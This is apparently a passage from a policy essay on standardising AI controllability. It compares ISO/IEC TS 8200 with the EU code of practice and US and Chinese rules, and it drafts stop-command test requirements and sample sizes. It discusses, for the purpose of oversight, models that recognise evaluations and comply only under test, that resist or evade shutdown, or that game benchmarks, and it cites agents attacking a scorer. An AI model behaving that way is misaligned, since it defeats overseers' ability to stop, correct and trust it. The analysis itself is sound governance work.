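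The word "modify" makes the code's definition of loss of control broader than the out-of-control state in TS 8200, in which a system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions. Suppose a developer can stop a model instantly but can't train it to stop misleading its users. People may have lost control of that model under the code, even though it is not out of control under TS 8200. The code also lists misalignment with human intent and resistance to goal modification among the possible causes of loss of control, so it covers a system's goals directly.

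TS 8200 is broader in another respect. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, uses "loss of control" only for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If the refund agent loses its connection to the supervisor for ten minutes, it is out of control under TS 8200, but an engineer can reconnect it, so the report's definition doesn't apply. A law that used the specification's term without a threshold for seriousness would make companies report many brief outages.

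Barrett and colleagues also describe *passive* loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight although they still could. TS 8200 has no term for this situation, in which every control point still works and the system still carries out any instruction it receives. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes policymakers as having to act without a shared, concrete understanding of "loss of control", which isn't surprising given how many meanings are in use.

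### What signatories have to do

For each risk, a signatory writes scenarios of how it could arise, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It then compares the results with *risk tiers* it has defined, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The code sometimes allows other criteria for risks that don't suit tiers, but not for loss of control. If the risk is unacceptable once a safety margin is included, the signatory may not go ahead until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again.

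The code gives no numbers for the tiers, so one company could set its limit where a model evades monitoring in 1% of attempts and another could set it at 20%. The tiers must refer to a model's capabilities, but referring to its propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways, is optional. A company could therefore define its loss-of-control tiers by how well a model can evade oversight and leave out how often it does so. TS 8200 has a similar gap between what a system can do and what it will do.

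The chapter mentions neither TS 8200 nor controllability. But under one of its recitals, a signatory might use an international standard to meet the parts of the chapter that the standard covers. To use TS 8200 this way, a company would have to identify a provision that the specification covers, most likely the duty to test whether safety measures work as planned and whether anything has circumvented or deactivated them. A stop function is one such measure, and TS 8200 could help specify which states the function works in and how to check the transition.

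### California, Illinois and China

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework describing how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. A developer could cite TS 8200 in its framework. But because the duty is to describe an approach, a developer that makes little use of standards might also comply by explaining what it does.

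Illinois SB 315 involves independent audits, which need criteria. If the criteria come from the developer's own framework, the audit can show only whether the developer kept its promises. A developer that promised to test its stop function once, and did, would pass. An external standard would let auditors compare developers and judge whether their promises were adequate.

A state can also reward the use of a standard without requiring it. According to Dhiman, Colorado's original AI Act let a company accused of breaking the law base an affirmative defence on its use of either ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, or a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST. Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026, but another legislature could offer a similar defence to companies that use a standard on control.

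China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, also from September 2025, includes preventing loss of control among its principles. The framework is guidance, so Chinese regulators would need another instrument to make a control standard binding. China appears to have led the work on TS 8200, so its standards bodies may be more inclined than others to use it.

### TS 8200 on five tests

A standard that supports rules like these should use binding wording, set thresholds that an assessor can measure, suit general-purpose models and agents, give outside assessors a role, and cover the AI system's goals.

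| Test | TS 8200 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding wording | Recommendations in clauses 1 to 5; a clause titled "Requirements" outside the free sample | Weak in the public clauses |
| Measurable thresholds | No time limits or failure rates in the public clauses; a clause on levels outside the free sample | Weak in the public clauses |
| Fit to general-purpose models and agents | Applies to any AI system but assumes known states and a fixed boundary | Partial |
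| Third-party assessment | A clause on verification and validation, and annexes with example documentation | Promising |
| Coverage of goals | Allows control over objectives but doesn't require it | Poor |

The missing thresholds are probably the easiest weakness to repair, because researchers have already developed numerical measures for the same definition of controllability. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) takes the definition from ISO/IEC 22989 and places it under "oversight", one of its eight dimensions of trustworthiness. For agents, the framework measures whether a person can interrupt or override the agent, and how reliably the agent waits for explicit confirmation before an irreversible or high-impact action. The test software sends stop signals through a channel separate from the agent's action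 loop, so the agent doesn't have to relay them.

Each measurement produces a score from 0 to 1, which Raza and colleagues convert into a band from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent). If an agent scores below 0.80 on waiting for confirmation, its overall oversight rating can't exceed band 1, however well it does on the other measurements. This rule is sensible because it keeps a good average from hiding a dangerous weakness.

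The default bands are much too generous for a stop button, though. For oversight measurements, as for accuracy in answering questions, any score of 0.8 or more counts as excellent. An agent that ignored one stop command in five would therefore get the top band for interruptibility. The paper presents its thresholds as defaults that need calibrating for each use, and a standard on control would have to do this first. (The paper also compares its framework with five ISO and ISO/IEC documents. TS 8200 isn't among them, although the list doesn't claim to be complete.)

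TS 8200's poor fit to general-purpose models is harder to fix. TS 8200 applies to systems and the EU chapter applies to models, though signatories must also consider the software that a model may become part of. In the refund agent example, the shop runs the software that can revoke the agent's access to the bank, but a different company trained the model that determines the agent's response to "please pause". The shop can test the stop function but can't change what the model was rewarded for. A requirement that covers both the system and the model needs to assign separate duties to the two companies.

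The EU code is more specific than the public clauses of TS 8200 about who should do the testing. Signatories must test the model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer, or if they searched early enough and found nobody suitable. Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The European Commission gives 20 working days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. The annexes of TS 8200 could complement the code if their example documents give outside evaluators a common format for reporting what they tested.

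### What a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 covers

Companies can already get an outside assessment of their AI governance under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard specifies a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. It has 38 controls, grouped under nine objectives. According to Dhiman, accredited bodies issue certificates that typically last three years, with annual audits.

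ISO/IEC 42001 does better than TS 8200 on binding wording and third-party assessment, but it governs the organisation, not a particular system. If the refund agent's supplier is certified, an auditor has checked that the supplier assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and acts on what it finds, but the agent might still ignore one pause command in fifty.

The certificate is useful after a test. If the supplier retrains the model in March, somebody has to notice that February's results no longer apply and order new tests. A management system can make a named person responsible for that, and a specification like TS 8200 can describe what to test. Dhiman warns against equating certification with legal conformity and sees a widening gap between existing instruments and agentic AI, so a certificate alone would be a poor basis for a rule on loss of control.

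### A sample requirement

An alignment-related requirement could have three layers, each with its own evidence. The wording below is a sketch, and the figure of 1 in 1,000 is an example.

- **Intervention works.** An authorised controller shall be able to pause or stop the system, including any copies and other agents it has started, within a time that the provider declares. The provider shall show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 commands fail under realistic conditions.
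- **The system does not act against intervention.** The system shall not disable, evade or delay an intervention, hide information that the controller needs, or get a person or another system to do so. Tests shall include cases in which the system would lose something by complying, and an independent assessor shall choose some of the cases.
- **The provider documents and evaluates the system's objectives.** The provider shall record what it intends the system to do and what it rewarded the system for in training. It shall test cases in which the two point to different actions, report any mismatch, and repeat the tests after each significant change.

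TS 8200 supports the layer on working interventions. It supplies the terms (controller, control point, state, transition), and its two conditions for controllability describe what the provider has to demonstrate. A rule would still have to add the time limit and the failure rate, and extend the system's boundary to the agents that system starts, because stopping one of OpenAI's agents in July would not have stopped the others.

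The specification only partly supports the layer on resistance, through its definition of a safe state. The EU code is more useful here because it lists collusion with other AI systems and harmful resistance to goal modification among the propensities that can be sources of risk.

The layer on objectives has almost no basis in the public clauses of TS 8200, but the EU code again provides part of it. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a specification of how they intend the model to operate, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message). They must also describe the training method in general terms. The code doesn't require them to compare the intended behavior with the training reward.

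That comparison would take little effort and could reveal some faults before anyone tests the system. For the delivery robot, the two entries would be "the parcel reaches the customer's door" and "the parcel leaves the compartment". An assessor could see the difference without examining the neural network, and could ask for a test in which dropping the parcel at the gate is quicker than taking it to the door. For the refund agent, the entries might be "decide claims correctly" and "close as many claims as possible". The test would then use claims that are slow to approve but quick to refuse, and check whether wrongful refusals rise when the queue is long.

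A system may acquire an aim that appears in neither entry, like the robot that learned to look for doormats, so documents can't reveal everything. To find such aims, evaluators would need to vary the circumstances widely, and they would still miss some cases. The duty to report mismatches is therefore more realistic than a duty to prove that the system has the right objective.

### How many tests a failure rate needs

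The requirement that fewer than 1 in 1,000 commands fail implies a minimum number of tests. If each command fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

A run without failures would be even less likely at higher failure rates. The bound is close to 3 divided by the number of trials.

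| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10,000 commands at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | about 1 |

The refund agent would have to pause on command about 3,000 times without a failure. At ten minutes each, the trials would take 500 hours, or five hours if the developers ran 100 copies at once. The same test on a delivery robot would be slow and expensive, so a regulator might accept simulations for most of the trials.

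If one of the 3,000 commands fails, the upper bound rises to about 0.16%, and the agent misses the target. To pass with one failure, the developers would have had to plan about 4,700 trials. They have to fix the number of trials in advance, since otherwise they could repeat the test until they get a clean run. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of passing a single test of 3,000 trials. But if its developers can run the test 20 times and submit the best result, the chance is about 64%. This is a strong reason for an outside assessor to run the test or at least receive every result.

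Trials can also fail to be independent. Suppose the developers write 30 scenarios and run each 100 times. If the agent either always pauses or never pauses in a given scenario, the repetitions add no information, and the 3,000 trials count as only 30. The upper bound is then 9.5% instead of 0.1%. A standard should therefore specify how varied the scenarios must be as well as how many trials to run. The scenarios should also resemble real use, because the bound applies only to situations like those in the test.

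### When a model recognises the test

The arithmetic depends on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. A model with *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise tests, might pause every time it recognises one but sometimes carry on when it doesn't.

Suppose the refund agent recognises 90% of the tests and always pauses in those. Only the remaining 10% are informative, so 3,000 trials without a failure support an upper bound of about 1% on the agent's failure rate in real use, ten times the apparent figure. If it recognises 99%, the bound is about 10%. If it recognises all of them, a million trials without a failure would not rule out that it ignores every real command. More trials don't solve the problem, because the assessor doesn't know what share the agent recognised.

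There is some practical evidence for this concern, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had discussed at length how a scorer would judge them. The EU code also addresses it. Its definition of deception includes a model's "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", and signatories must use methods that minimise the risk of deception during tests. The code also requires *external validity*, which means that test results should be a reasonable guide to behaviour elsewhere. Signatories decide how to achieve this, but the code suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real one.

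For stop commands, it may be better to remove the difference between tests and real use. A supervisor could pause the working refund agent at random moments, on real claims, and record whether it stops. The agent couldn't identify these drills as fake because the commands would be real. A shop that did this ten times a day would have 3,000 trials in ten months at little cost. However, the drills would mostly take place on ordinary days, and an agent could comply with all of them and still resist when much more was at stake. Nobody could safely run such a drill on a system that controls a power station and has just concluded that its operators are mistaken.

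Assessors can also look for signs of awareness in the model's chain of thought or its internal activations. This works less well as reasoning becomes harder to read. The European Commission gives a less legible chain of thought as an example of information that may be relevant to whether safety measures work. It says signatories should report this to the AI Office when it materially changes the risks.

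Evaluation awareness affects the three layers differently. If a bank rejects every payment once the supervisor revokes the agent's access, it doesn't matter whether the agent knew it was being tested. The results for such a control point depend on the bank's software, so the arithmetic is sound as long as the agent can't find another way to pay. Results on resistance and objectives depend on the model's choices, so evaluation awareness can invalidate them completely.

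### Standardising now or waiting

The main argument for writing a standard now is that the rules already apply. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. Without a common standard, each company defines its own tiers and tests, and regulators can't easily compare the results. The EU chapter can be a starting point for global standards, according to its drafters.

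Standards also take a long time to develop. ISO and IEC took 32 months to get TS 8200 from its first recorded date to publication. If SC 42 started a successor at the review due in April 2027 and worked at the same speed, it would publish around the end of 2029. A committee that waited for researchers to settle how to measure a model's objectives might not publish until well into the 2030s.

The best argument for waiting is that a premature standard could certify unsafe systems. Once a standard has a fixed set of tests, developers can train models to pass them, and buyers who see the certificate may relax other precautions. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that developers can game benchmarks and that a high score doesn't guarantee how a system will behave in deployment. A certificate stating that a model does not resist shutdown would be especially misleading if the model could recognise the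 tests.

Revision is slow as well. The EU chapter's drafters recommended updating it at regular intervals, such as every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. The 2027 review of TS 8200 would only begin the process of changing it.

These arguments apply to different layers, so a committee could standardise some layers fully now and others only partly. The engineering and statistics behind a stop test are mature enough for binding wording and a numerical threshold. For resistance and objectives, a standard could for now require companies to test and to report their methods and results, without setting a pass mark. Independent assessors could keep some of the test scenarios secret and replace them regularly without a vote by national bodies each time. This would make it harder to train systems for the test.

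At the 2027 review, SC 42 could start by turning the recommendations on system states into requirements and adding a declared time limit for interventions. It could also add a requirement, missing from the public clauses, that a system shall not interfere with its own control points. Assessors could check part of that requirement immediately, for example by confirming that the refund agent has no permission to change the supervisor's access. The rest would have to wait for better tests of how models behave when they detect no sign of being checked.
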